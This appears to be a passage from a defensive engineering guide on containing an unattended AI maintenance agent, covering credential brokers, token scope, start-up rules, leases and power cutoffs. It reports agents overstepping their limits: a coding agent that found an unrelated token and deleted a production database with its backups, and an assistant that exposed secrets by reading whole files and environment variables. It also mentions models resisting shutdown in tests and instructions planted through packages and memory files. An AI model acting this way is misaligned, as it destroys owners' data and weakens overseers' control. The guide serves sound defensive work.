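The article acknowledges the problem of shared accounts and recommends a sandbox with its own key agent, read-only keys for code repositories, and short-lived certificates. These precautions provide most of the safety, but the article's worked example omits them and loads `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a default file name that many people use for their main key.

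The maintenance agent can safely use a key agent if it has its own. The engineer runs this key agent on the host, outside the sandbox, loads only the maintenance certificate and its key, and passes the socket into the sandbox. Because the relay into a microVM is not an SSH client, the key agent may treat the sandbox's requests as local, so she should start it with `-P ''` to block extra libraries. If the maintenance agent misuses the socket, the forced command still limits it to restarting the service. For web requests, a credential broker can play a similar role by adding tokens outside the sandbox.

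### Checking what the maintenance agent can see

The harness should run this script as an ordinary tool call in the folder that holds the repository, so that the script inherits the same access as the agent's other commands:

```
#!/bin/sh
echo "== account";   id
echo "== variables"; env -0 | cut -z -d= -f1 | tr '\0' '\n' | sort
echo "== sockets";   find / -path /proc -prune -o \
                       -type s -writable -print 2>/dev/null
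echo "== keys";      ssh-add -l
echo "== helpers";   git config --show-origin --name-only \
                       --get-regexp '^credential'
echo "== files";     ls -d ~/.ssh/id_* ~/.git-credentials ~/.netrc \
                       ~/.aws ~/.azure ~/.config/gcloud ~/.config/gh \
                       ~/.docker ~/.kube 2>/dev/null
```

The script prints variable names without their values, so it doesn't copy tokens into the log. The file list covers common places where Git, cloud, container and Kubernetes tools save logins. The engineer should add any others her team uses.

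| Part of the output | Expected result | A likely cause of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One that no person uses, without administrator rights | Someone started the agent under her own account |
| Variables | `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` and ordinary settings such as `PATH`; no tokens, passwords or `GIT_ASKPASS` | The agent inherited a person's session |
| Sockets | The maintenance key agent's socket, plus the operating system's own | An editor, a forwarded login or a shared folder |
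| Keys | The maintenance certificate and its key | The socket leads to a person's key agent |
| Helpers | None | Git settings copied from a laptop |
| Files | None | Someone logged in to a service from the agent's account |

The operating system's sockets vary between machines, so the engineer should identify each one the first time and save the list for comparison. Some tools use sockets that have no file, so `find` does not list them. On Linux, `ss -xl` lists both kinds.

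She should run the script twice, once with nobody connected and once while she is logged in to the host with her editor open. The two outputs should be identical. Huang's agent would have failed a test of its repository access only with the editor open.

Finally, she should try a forbidden login from inside the sandbox while she is still connected:

```
ssh -J maint-agent@10.0.7.5 ops@10.0.8.11 true
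```

The bastion should relay the connection, and server A should refuse the login. If the command succeeds, the agent can use an engineer's key, and the job should not run until she has found out how.

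## Lending access without handing over the secret

A key agent handles only SSH logins, but the maintenance agent also has to identify itself to the code server, the package mirror and its model provider. These accept tokens, which are strings of characters that a program sends with each web request. Most services accept a token from anyone who has it. People often keep tokens in a settings file or an environment variable, where an agent can read them, and agents have used tokens they found there for purposes nobody intended.

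### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single call to its hosting provider, Railway. The agent was the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

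The agent had run into a login problem in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and looked for a token that would let it delete a storage volume. It found one in an unrelated file, according to Crane, whom The Daily WTF quotes. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. He agrees that the token covered everything in the customer's account, and concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes at once. The API call also made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway later recovered all the data, after a 30-hour outage according to Computing's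 *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that users now also had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API.

The undo period is the more dependable fix because it works whichever token the caller has. A narrower token might have helped less than Railway implies. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project. These limit where a caller can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limits on which actions it can take. If the domains and the database belonged to the same project, a project token could probably also have deleted the database.

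The agent also had a written rule against destructive commands. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, treats the case as proof that such rules are only reminders. The rule it quotes mentions only Git commands, so the case is weak evidence for that claim.

### The ten-session exposure

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported a slower leak, in which a coding assistant exposed the same passwords in ten sessions over three weeks. The security vendor NordLayer discovered the leak with a product called AI Scout.

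An engineer asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. Under the project's instructions, the assistant had to get one GitLab token from a settings file that also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. It read the whole file every time, which sent all of these secrets to an outside AI service. Later, when it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it read every environment variable on the computer and exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

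NordLayer has a product to sell and did not name the company. But any secret an agent prints goes to its model with the rest of the command's output, so the secret leaves the organization if the model runs on a provider's computers.

Attackers have exploited this tendency to read everything. Docker describes a poisoned package that checked the victim's machine for an AI coding agent and told it to search for secrets. Moving secrets out of files may not protect them either. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) explains that its sandboxes kept an account's API credential in memory, and that anyone with a shell in a default sandbox could become administrator and read it. Daytona patched the flaw the day it received the report.

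### How a credential broker works

A credential broker keeps the real token outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests on their way out. The Airlock prototype and Tracekit Box both do this. Ghosh describes the second in enough detail to follow a request through it:

1. The operator gives the broker the real token, the exact host that may receive it, and the header it belongs in. A header is a labelled line at the start of a web request.
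2. The sandbox receives a placeholder, such as `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 digits and letters.
3. A program in the sandbox sends a request with the placeholder where the token should be. The program needs no changes.
4. The broker checks the host and the header. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the broker can read, the broker blocks the request and records the attempt.
5. If both are correct, the broker puts in the real token and sends the request.
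6. The broker searches the response for the real token and blanks it out, because some services repeat parts of a request in their replies.
7. The log records the token's name and the host that received it, but never the token itself.

The broker has to decrypt traffic for steps 4 to 6, as the network filter does. Tracekit Box limits the certificate it uses for this to the hosts that receive tokens. Its search in step 6 covers the plain token and four common encodings, so it would miss a token returned in any other form.

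A broker also recognises only the secrets it already has, so if the agent's token can create further tokens, the agent can request a new one and read it in the reply.

A broker's larger limit is that it prevents theft but not misuse. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a broker, the agent would have sent its request to an approved host with the placeholder in the right header, the broker would have added the real token, and Railway would still have deleted the database. A rule about web addresses would not have helped, because Railway's API takes domain changes and deletions at the same address. Only a narrower token or a check on the request's contents could have stopped the deletion.

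### What remains readable inside

| Product | What stays outside the sandbox | What the agent can still read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent environments | The application's API key; other services' credentials, if the customer sets up a broker | The environment key, and any secret the customer puts inside |
| OpenShell | The key for model calls that go through its router | Any other credential the customer puts inside |
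| Tracekit Box | Every secret the operator has registered | Placeholders, and any secret that nobody registered |

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that the agent's code can read the environment key. That key can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service, so leaving it readable is a reasonable compromise. The customer has to build or buy the broker for other services. OpenAI also warns that a secrets manager doesn't protect a secret if the customer copies it into the sandbox.

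NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) claims more than its explanation supports. OpenShell's router removes whatever key the agent supplies with a model call and adds the real one. For other credentials, NVIDIA relies on blocking access to files and refusing connections to unapproved hosts. Ghosh's comparison understates OpenShell's protection by listing it among products that do not keep keys out at all.

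Tracekit Box leaves common credential files out of the sandbox and won't start if a registered secret appears anywhere in the project, but it can't detect a password that someone pasted into ordinary source code and forgot. In Ghosh's tests, the real secret reached its approved host in the approved header, and the broker blocked the placeholder in a different header.

### Scope, audience, lifetime and revocation

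A token's scope is the set of actions it permits, such as reading one repository. Its audience is the service that should accept it. If a token has no audience, it may work at every service that trusts the same issuer. A compromised service could then use the tokens it receives to log in elsewhere.

An agent's access should not let it create more credentials. It also helps to limit who else can create them. In NordLayer's second case, an assistant's official connection did not let it read a company's internal pages. An employee asked whether a new API token would give the assistant access, and it did.

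A 90-day token lasts 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute one. If a thief copies each at a random moment in its life, the 90-day token has an average of 45 days left and the 15-minute token has seven and a half minutes.

This comparison assumes that the thief can't get another token. Many services issue a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. If the agent holds a refresh token that works for 90 days, it can collect 8,640 access tokens in that time without losing access. The short lifetime then protects only against someone who finds a single access token, for example in an old log.

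Temporary credentials have the same weakness whenever the agent can read each new set. BeyondTrust found two flaws in Amazon's toolkit for agent sandboxes that could let an attacker run commands in a sandbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*. The researchers did not break out of the sandbox, but they could read the temporary credentials inside it. An intruder who stays in the sandbox can normally read the replacements too, so the damage depends mostly on what the credentials permit. BeyondTrust recommends supplying no credentials if the code doesn't need Amazon's other services, and warns that misuse could look like normal activity in the logs. Amazon has fixed both flaws, and customers need version 1.18.1 or later of the toolkit.

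The broker should therefore hold the refresh token and stop renewing the agent's access when the job ends. The agent should have no way to extend that access.

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. GitGuardian advises doing this at the service that issued it, since deleting a token from a file or a broker leaves any stolen copy working. Some services, however, check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has revoked it. They accept a revoked token until it expires, so revoking a token with a 15-minute lifetime may not take effect for up to 15 minutes.

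For new software, GitGuardian's first choice is workload identity, in which the cloud platform confirms a running program's identity so that nobody has to store a lasting secret. Next come short-lived tokens under OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, and then credentials that a secrets manager creates on demand. Long-lived API keys come last, for services that offer nothing better.

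### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*. A company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write usage statistics in a system folder that also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

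A confused deputy is a program that uses authority given by one party to carry out a request from another. For example, a compiler was given permission to write to files so that it could record statistics. It had no reason to use that permission for a user's output, but the operating system allowed it to because the system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file.

A credential broker is in the same position, because it holds the engineer's tokens and takes requests from an agent. Ghosh found such a fault in Tracekit Box before its release. A malformed request could go over a connection to an approved host but name a different site. Some servers would have forwarded it to that site with the real token attached, and the log would have shown only the approved host. Tracekit Box now refuses these requests.

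### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and keeps the real keys with a broker on the host. Developers can install kits, which are packaged agent configurations that third parties may write. Each kit lists the domains that should receive a key. From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, the software prompted the developer to approve those domains and recorded the answer.

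The broker never checked the recorded domains. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), it checked only that the developer had approved a kit's use of that service, such as Anthropic's, then sent the key to whatever domains the kit's current version listed. A developer could therefore approve a kit with an honest destination, and an update could change that destination without a new prompt. The approval remained in force even after the developer deleted the sandbox. Peyton Kennedy disclosed the flaw on 30 November in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, and Docker released a fix the same day.

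Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy Anthropic key and a test server on his own machine. Twelve other built-in services share the same code, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Keys stored in the usual way are available to every sandbox on the machine, so one bad kit could expose a key that several projects use.

The log recorded the connection as allowed and did not mention the key, so a victim would more likely first notice strange charges or unfamiliar activity in a repository. PCQuest recommends watching for both. The Hacker News found no reports of attacks. On the newest version of the standard severity scale, Kennedy rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rates it 5.6, both medium. Kennedy's score on the older version is 8.2, which is high.

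Version 0.55.0 sends keys only to approved destinations. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* adds that this version keeps separate approvals for API keys and OAuth tokens, and treats an approval that lists no destination as missing. The flaw was present for 76 days. Anyone who ran third-party kits on an earlier version should upgrade, review the approvals and replace any key that a kit could have redirected.

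Docker had fixed a related fault in Docker Hub, its library of container images, two months earlier. When a user converted an account into an organisation, Docker Hub transferred the account's access tokens to the organisation's new owner without asking that person. The creator of a token could then have used it to act as the new owner, according to SC Media's *Docker Hub critical vulnerability allowed token misuse*. Docker found no sign that anyone had done so, and deactivated the transferred tokens.

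In both cases, an old approval still worked after its meaning had changed. A broker should bind each credential to a destination, check that destination on every request, and ask for approval again whenever the destination, scope or owner changes.

People stop reading prompts when they see too many, as Anthropic found with its permission requests, but these prompts can be rare. Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends pinning add-ons to exact versions, so that an update arrives only when someone chooses to install it. The broker can then show just the line that changed, such as a new domain. For a nightly job, the broker should withhold the credential until an engineer has reviewed the change.

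A separate firewall would have helped here as well. Kennedy found that a malicious kit could add its own server to the sandbox's network allowlist, but the kit could not have changed the rules on an office firewall.

### An agent's own identity

Coding agents usually use the developer's tokens. In GitGuardian's words, the agent "operates as you". This has the same drawbacks as any shared account, and revoking the agent's access also locks the developer out.

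An agent with its own identity has its own account, permissions and name in the log. This suits the maintenance agent, which does the same work every night no matter who set it up.

Giving an agent its own fixed permissions suits a shared assistant less well. Suppose an agent answers staff questions from a company's documents, and its account can read all of them. A junior employee could ask it to summarise the salary file, and the agent would become a confused deputy, using its own access for someone who lacks it. The permissions should depend on who is asking, so the agent has to act on that person's behalf.

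Token exchange allows this without hiding the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the method in 2020 as RFC 8693. It works like this:

1. The user logs in and receives a token in her own name.
2. The agent's software sends her token and the agent's own token to an authorisation server, and names the service it wants to use.
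3. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this user.
4. The server issues a new token for that one service, usually with a narrower scope and a shorter life than hers.
5. The service checks what the user may do, and records both names.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "engineer@internal.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "docs-assistant" },
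  "aud":   "https://docs.internal.example",
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "exp":   1796083200
}
```

In the new token, `sub` identifies the user, `act` the agent and `aud` the audience, while `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. Identifying both the user and the agent is called delegation in RFC 8693. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token identifies only the user and the log doesn't show the agent, so a team has to ask for delegation. The team should also make a test request and read the log entry, because a service may accept the token and still record only `sub`.

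SSH has no exact equivalent, but each certificate contains an identifier that the server records in its log at login. If an engineer starts an extra run during the day, the identifier for that run can include both her name and the agent's.

Standards bodies are still working out how much of this needs to change for agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The project builds largely on existing standards such as OAuth, and one open question is how to record what an agent does for a user. At the IETF, a working group called WIMSE is developing standards for how programs prove their identity to one another across systems, and individual engineers have submitted drafts specifically about AI agents. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six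 months unless someone renews it, so a vendor's claim to support one means little without the draft's name and version. RFC 8693 is finished, which makes it the safer choice for now.

### The maintenance agent's credentials

| Purpose | Scope | Lifetime | Holder | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the model | Model replies only, with a monthly spending limit | 90 days | Broker | Delete the key at the provider |
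| Read the repository | Read `/team/app.git` on the code server | 15 minutes, renewable for up to an hour | Broker | Disable the agent's account on the code server |
| Fetch packages | Read `/approved/` on the mirror | 15 minutes, renewable for up to an hour | Broker | Disable the agent's account on the mirror |
| Restart the service | Log in as `maint-agent` on the bastion and `restart-app` on the two servers | One hour | Key agent on the host | Remove `maint-agent` from the bastion's `AllowUsers`, reload SSH and end open sessions |

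The agent itself holds three placeholders and a socket. Each token belongs to this agent alone, so the engineer can revoke one without stopping another job. OpenAI's workloads, by contrast, shared a login on their package mirror.

The broker can run beside the network filter on the host, since the filter already decrypts requests to check their paths. The broker needs at least as much isolation as the filter, because anyone who took over the broker would have every token in the table except the SSH certificate.

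The first row is the weakest. Many model providers issue keys that last until someone deletes them, so the engineer has to replace this one herself every 90 days. If it leaked on the first day, a thief could use it for almost three months, and the spending limit would be the main protection.

The table also omits the credential that the broker uses each night to prove its identity to the service that issues the two 15-minute tokens. This credential is usually long-lived. The engineer can store it in the host's security chip, where software can use it but not copy it out, and allow it to request only those two tokens.

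## Rules for when an agent may start, and start again

Most of the maintenance agent's credentials expire within an hour, but every new run gets fresh ones. If the agent can start again whenever it stops, the short lifetimes achieve little. The engineer therefore needs start-up rules, which set what may start the agent, what must be true first, and whether it may start again after a stop.

### What can start an agent

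An agent can start with nobody present when a timer fires, a machine boots, a service manager restarts it after a failure, a message arrives, an event occurs in a code repository, or another program launches it. Defaults vary widely. systemd, the service manager on most Linux machines, restarts a failed program only if configured to. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first-time set-up of OpenClaw, the agent that Huang ran around the clock, creates a job that runs the agent every 30 minutes. An unofficial guide, codedocs' *Autonomous Behavior*, lists incoming messages and webhooks as other triggers. Webhooks are requests that one web service sends another to report an event.

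| Trigger | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Timer | OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes. A systemd service has no timer until someone writes one. |
| Boot or login | A systemd service starts at boot only after someone enables it. OpenClaw's Mac app starts the agent at login. |
| Failure | systemd leaves the program stopped. Kubernetes restarts it, and so does OpenClaw's Mac app after a crash. |
| Incoming message | OpenClaw can start a run. |
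| Repository event | Nothing happens until someone sets up a webhook or workflow. |
| Another program | Any program under the same account can usually run the agent's start command. |

Turning off one trigger often leaves others working. OpenClaw has a control for its regular checks, but it affects only the default jobs, and a finished background command can start a run without a schedule. On Linux, systemd does not restart a service that someone stopped on purpose, but the service's next timer still starts it. Debian's copy of the systemd manual also describes `Upholds=`, a setting that lets one service restart another whenever the other is not running, even if an engineer has just stopped it.

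Messages and repository events also let outsiders choose when an agent starts and some of what it reads. On a public repository, anyone can open an issue, so a stranger could start the agent and plant an instruction in the same step.

Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how, in August 2025, malicious packages released for the build tool Nx started coding agents already installed on victims' machines. The sandbox where the maintenance agent installs packages should therefore contain no copy of the harness.

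The maintenance agent needs only a timer to start it. To find any other triggers, the engineer can run `systemctl list-timers --all` and `systemctl list-dependencies --reverse` on the host. She should also look for duplicate installations, since stopping one copy does not stop another. OpenClaw's *Gateway service and process* recommends a status check that searches for these extra services.

### The order of a start

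The agent should start last, after everything that limits it:

1. The network rules load, on the host and the office firewall.
2. Logging starts, and a test entry reaches its destination.
3. The credential broker starts.
4. The host checks the agent's configuration against a signed copy.
5. The host opens an empty copy of the sandbox and confirms that it cannot contact an address off the allowlist.
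6. The agent starts, under an account without administrator rights.

If any step fails, nothing after it runs, which engineers call failing closed. Podala Narasimha's sample Kubernetes policy sets `failurePolicy: Fail`, which rejects an agent's request if the system cannot evaluate the rule. By default, GitLab's agent jobs continue even if their sandbox software fails to start.

For step 4, the engineer signs the approved configuration on her own computer, and the host keeps only the public half of the signing key. The host can check a signature but can't create one, so an agent in the sandbox could not make an altered file look approved. The signature should cover everything that shapes a run, including the prompt, the list of tools, the allowlist, the volume caps and a fingerprint of the sandbox image, as well as a version number. The host should refuse any version older than the last one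 it ran. Otherwise someone could reuse an old configuration with a known mistake, because its signature would still be valid.

### When the agent starts before its firewall

Suppose the network comes up immediately, the agent starts one second later, and the firewall rules load two seconds after that:

```
seconds     0         1         2         3
            |         |         |         |
network     up --------------------------------->
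agent                 starts ------------------->
firewall                                  loads ->
                      |<--- no limits --->|
```

A one-gigabit connection can carry 250 MB in those two seconds. The harm can also last much longer than the gap. Many firewalls check only new connections, so one that the agent opened during the gap may stay open all night.

A sample service file in clawman's *Daemon Setup* (2026), another unofficial OpenClaw guide, starts the agent after the network and does not mention a firewall. Many Linux firewalls load before the network, so the rules may be in place before the agent starts. But if the rules fail to load, the agent starts without them. In systemd, `After=` sets only the order in which services start. The engineer also needs `Requires=`, which keeps the agent from starting if the firewall service fails, or `BindsTo=`, which also stops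 the agent if the firewall service stops later.

The same race can occur in Kubernetes, which runs containers in groups called Pods. Its specification requires network plugins to isolate a new Pod before any container in it starts. A GitHub comment from June 2024 quotes Amazon's documentation for a plugin that instead set up a Pod's network rules while the Pod was starting, and allowed all traffic until they were ready. Teams that use the plugin should check its current behaviour and, if it offers a mode that blocks traffic until the rules load, use that mode.

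Even with a sound plugin, a container in a Pod may start before another container it depends on is ready. Linkerd's *What really happens at startup* (2022) explains that Kubernetes starts a Pod's ordinary containers in the listed order, but normally doesn't wait for one to be ready before starting the next. An agent listed after its log collector may therefore start before logging works. Kubernetes' *Init Containers* describes two remedies. Checks can run in init containers, which must finish before the ordinary containers start. A log collector can run as a sidecar container, which starts before the main container and keeps running.

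systemd also has two places for checks, and they fail differently. If an `ExecStartPre=` command fails, the service does not start, but systemd then tries again if the service is set to restart after failures. If an `ExecCondition=` command fails with an ordinary error, systemd skips the start and does not retry. It doesn't mark the service as failed either, so the engineer needs another way to learn that nothing ran. She should also look for stray hyphens, because a hyphen in front of an `ExecStartPre=` command makes systemd ignore its failure.

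### What machine safety requires after a stop

Factories have long had to keep machines from starting at the wrong moment. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14118, 2017) reports "a significant number of hazardous events" in which machines started unexpectedly after someone had stopped them for repairs. One cause it lists is power returning after an interruption.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, sets the rule for emergency stops. Once someone presses the button, the stop stays in force and blocks every start command until a person resets it by hand. Under the standard, "The reset shall not initiate machine start up," so starting the machine must take a separate action. A companion standard, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1), covers the electrical equipment that carries out the stop.

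The European Union's Machinery Regulation has similar requirements. According to the manufacturer ABB, it applies to machinery placed on the market from 20 January 2027. Machines must not start unexpectedly when power or a network connection returns. A machine in automatic mode may restart without a person only if this creates no hazard.

The reasoning behind these rules also applies to agents, although the rules exist to protect people from dangerous machinery and an agent that restarts a web service is unlikely to injure anyone. The person who releases a stop may not know why someone else pressed it, so releasing it should do as little as possible. IDEC's *Intended resetting* quotes a further requirement from ISO 13850 that someone must inspect the machine for the cause before releasing the button. IDEC, which makes such buttons, also describes a switch that each worker can lock with a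 personal padlock, so that nobody can restart the machine while a colleague is still inside it.

Stopping an agent can work the same way. The person who stops the agent creates a record with their name, the time and the reason, on a machine the agent can't reach. Only that person, or a deputy named in advance, can clear the record. If two engineers have each recorded a stop, both must clear theirs. Clearing the last record permits the next scheduled run but does not start the agent.

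### Crashes and deliberate stops

A crash is different, because nobody decided that the agent should stop. An engineer who had to approve every restart would lose time and learn to approve without looking. The host can restart a crashed agent without approval, as long as it counts the attempts.

The usual server settings are a poor guide to how many times an agent should be allowed to restart. Allot (2020), in *Add RestartSec directive and increase StartLimitBurst*, explains that under systemd's default limits, a crashing service restarts five times in quick succession, then stays stopped until someone restarts it. Allot lengthened the wait to ten seconds so that his service would never reach the limit. This is sensible for a service that other people depend on, but an agent needs the limit as protection. The clawman sample also avoids the limit, perhaps by accident, because it sets `Restart=always`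 with a five-second wait and systemd by default counts only the starts within ten seconds. An agent that crashed immediately each time would start about 17,000 times a day.

Limits on a run should also apply to all of the night's attempts combined. If the volume caps reset with each attempt, three attempts could send out three times as much data.

| How the run ended | When the agent may start again |
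|---|---|
| It finished | The next night |
| The harness crashed | Two minutes later, at most twice a night |
| The power failed | The next night, even if the server switches itself back on sooner |
| A start-up check failed | After a named person clears the stop |
| A person or an alert stopped it | After a named person clears the stop |
| Nobody knows | After a named person clears the stop |

The engineer could reasonably allow no restarts for a job this unimportant. She would occasionally miss a night's updates, but she would have one less setting to get wrong.

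### Leases

A stop record has no effect on a running agent unless something acts on it. A lease solves this by letting the agent run only until a set time, which something outside the agent must keep extending. If the extensions stop for any reason, the agent stops when its time runs out.

Suppose a lease lasts ten minutes and a control machine renews it every three. If the control machine fails, the agent keeps running for ten minutes if the lease has just been renewed, but only seven if it was about to be renewed, because three minutes have already passed. In general, the agent stops no sooner than the lease's length minus the renewal interval, and no later than the lease's full length, after the control machine fails.

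The same numbers determine how long an outage the agent can survive. After a successful renewal, the control machine tries again at three, six and nine minutes. An outage that begins just before the three-minute attempt must end before the nine-minute attempt, so the agent survives any outage shorter than six minutes. It might survive an outage of almost nine minutes if that outage began just after a renewal.

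| Lease | Renewed every | Agent stops after renewals end | Survives any outage shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 seconds | 40–60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 7–10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45–60 minutes | 30 minutes |

A one-minute lease leaves a misbehaving agent little time to act, but restarting a network switch could end every job in the building. If this happened often, somebody would probably lengthen the lease or turn it off. An hour-long lease outlasts most outages but gives a misbehaving agent up to an hour. The choice depends on how much damage the agent could do in that time and how much work an interruption would waste. An agent halfway through a two-day calculation needs either a longer lease or to save its progress often. Ten minutes suits the maintenance agent, which can redo its work the next night.

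The control machine should renew the lease only if no stop has been recorded and no alert is open. That way, an alert ends the run even if nobody responds to it. In OpenAI's September incident, the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running for hours after the alert. A ten-minute lease tied to that alert should have ended the run within ten minutes.

Industrial equipment already uses the same principle. The European Union's regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

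Two systemd features resemble leases but are weaker. The watchdog requires regular signals from the service itself, so it shows that the program is working, not that anyone still wants it to run. `RuntimeMaxSec=` ends a service after a set time, but some types of service can extend that time, and a service set to restart after failures will start again when its time runs out.

The program that enforces the lease has to run outside the sandbox. It should measure elapsed time, so that changing the clock does not extend the lease. An agent that took over the host could still ignore the expiry, and the engineer would then have to cut the power.

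### Files that shape the next start

An agent that can't start itself may still be able to change what happens at its next start. Several kinds of file allow this:

- **Timers and service files** set when the agent starts and under which account.
- **Hooks** are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as the beginning of a session.
- **Instruction files** tell the model how to behave, and many harnesses load them from the project folder.
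- **Memory files** carry notes from one run to the next.

If the agent can write to any of these, one bad run can affect every later one. For example, when the agent copies a planted instruction into its notes, the instruction becomes part of the next run's context. Podala Narasimha lists this as one of his ten threats.

OpenClaw gives each scheduled job private notes, which the agent can rewrite during a run and which the next run reads. The agent can't use this feature to reach other jobs' notes, and OpenClaw no longer reads its schedule or checklist from a file in the agent's workspace. Both limits are useful, but the notes still reach the model without anyone reviewing them. Deleting a job's notes to keep it from running can also fail, because by default the regular check skips a run if its checklist is empty, but not if the checklist is missing.

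Files written by other people can be just as dangerous. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. In versions before 1.0.111, code in the project could run before the user answered, a flaw published in October 2025 as CVE-2025-59536. Updating fixes it, but a nightly job still has nobody to answer the prompt.

The maintenance agent should therefore ignore any settings, hooks and instruction files in the repository and load only the signed ones. Its sandbox should start each night from the same clean image, with no memory of earlier runs. But this means the agent can't learn from its mistakes, and may spend twenty minutes every night on a package that never installs. It can describe the problem in its morning report, which later runs don't read. If the engineer agrees, she can add a line about it to the instructions and sign the new version.

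### The maintenance agent's start-up rules

The control machine can be the one that stores the bastion's logs. It connects to the host to renew the lease, so the host needs no new entry on the firewall's allowlist. These are the rules in full:

1. Only the host's timer starts the agent, at 02:00 UTC. Booting, messages and repository events do not. An engineer may start an extra run by hand, after asking the control machine for a lease.
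2. If the host is off at 02:00, it skips that night's run.
3. The network rules, logging, the broker and the lease enforcer start first, in that order. If any of them stops later, the agent stops too.
4. The agent does not start unless it has a valid lease, its configuration matches the signed copy, and the sandbox cannot contact an outside address.
5. The control machine grants the first lease at 01:58. Each lease lasts ten minutes, and the control machine renews it every three. No lease for the nightly run extends past 03:00.
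6. The control machine refuses a lease while there is a recorded stop or an open alert. If a start-up check fails, it records a stop itself.
7. After a crash, the host may restart the agent twice, two minutes apart. All three attempts share one night's volume caps.
8. Only the person named in a stop record, or a named deputy, may clear it, after writing down the cause. Clearing it starts nothing.
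9. The agent cannot write to its timer, hooks, instructions or settings, and it keeps no memory between runs.
10. If the agent has not reported success by 03:00, the control machine sends the engineer a message.

Most of the host's part fits in one systemd service file:

```
[Unit]
BindsTo=maint-filter.service maint-log.service
BindsTo=maint-broker.service maint-lease.service
After=maint-filter.service maint-log.service
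After=maint-broker.service maint-lease.service
StartLimitIntervalSec=12h
StartLimitBurst=3

[Service]
Type=exec
User=maint-vm
ExecCondition=/usr/local/sbin/lease-valid
ExecCondition=/usr/local/sbin/config-matches-signature
ExecCondition=/usr/local/sbin/outside-blocked
ExecStart=/usr/local/sbin/run-maint-agent
Restart=on-failure
RestartSec=2min
RuntimeMaxSec=1h
```

The file has no `[Install]` section, so nobody can enable the service at boot by accident. The `After=` lines make the agent wait for the four supporting services. Each of those services needs its own `After=` line to start in the right order.

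`StartLimitBurst=3` allows the first start and two restarts within twelve hours. The three checks run again before every restart. If the agent is still running after an hour, `RuntimeMaxSec=` ends it and systemd tries to start it again, but by then the lease has expired and the first check blocks the restart.

When a lease runs out, the lease enforcer should stop the agent with `systemctl stop`. If it killed the process directly, systemd would treat the exit as a crash and try to restart the agent.

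## Cutting power from outside the agent's reach

An expired lease would not stop the maintenance agent if it had taken over its host, so the engineer also needs a way to cut the power. A power switch is the last control because it doesn't rely on any software on the machine. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the switch must not depend on the agent's machine. However, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), many of the same results may be evidence that such resistance is not widespread.

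Cutting the power to a server is hard because manufacturers build servers to stay on. Many have two power supplies, run from a battery when the mains power fails, and restart by themselves when it returns. Any one of these features can prevent a shutdown or reverse it.

### Six places to stop a machine

The engineer can stop the agent's process, its virtual machine or the server it runs on, or cut power to a larger part of the building. Two devices let her cut power remotely. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that can turn the server on and off. A power distribution unit (PDU) feeds the machines in a rack and can often switch individual outlets on and off.

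| Level | Typical speed | What is lost | Who can use it | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Up to 90 seconds under systemd's defaults | The unfinished task | An administrator on the host | The host and its network |
| Virtual machine | About a second, if forced | Everything in the VM's memory | An administrator on the host | The host and its network |
| BMC | A few seconds, if forced | The whole server's memory | Anyone with a BMC login | The server's board, and sometimes its network card |
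| PDU outlet | A second or two | The same, and the BMC stops too | Anyone with a PDU login | Nothing, if the PDU has its own network |
| Rack breaker | Seconds | Every machine on that breaker | Someone standing at the rack | Nothing |
| Room emergency power-off | Seconds | Every machine in the room | Anyone in the room | Nothing |

These times leave out the wait for somebody to wake up, log in or walk to the rack.

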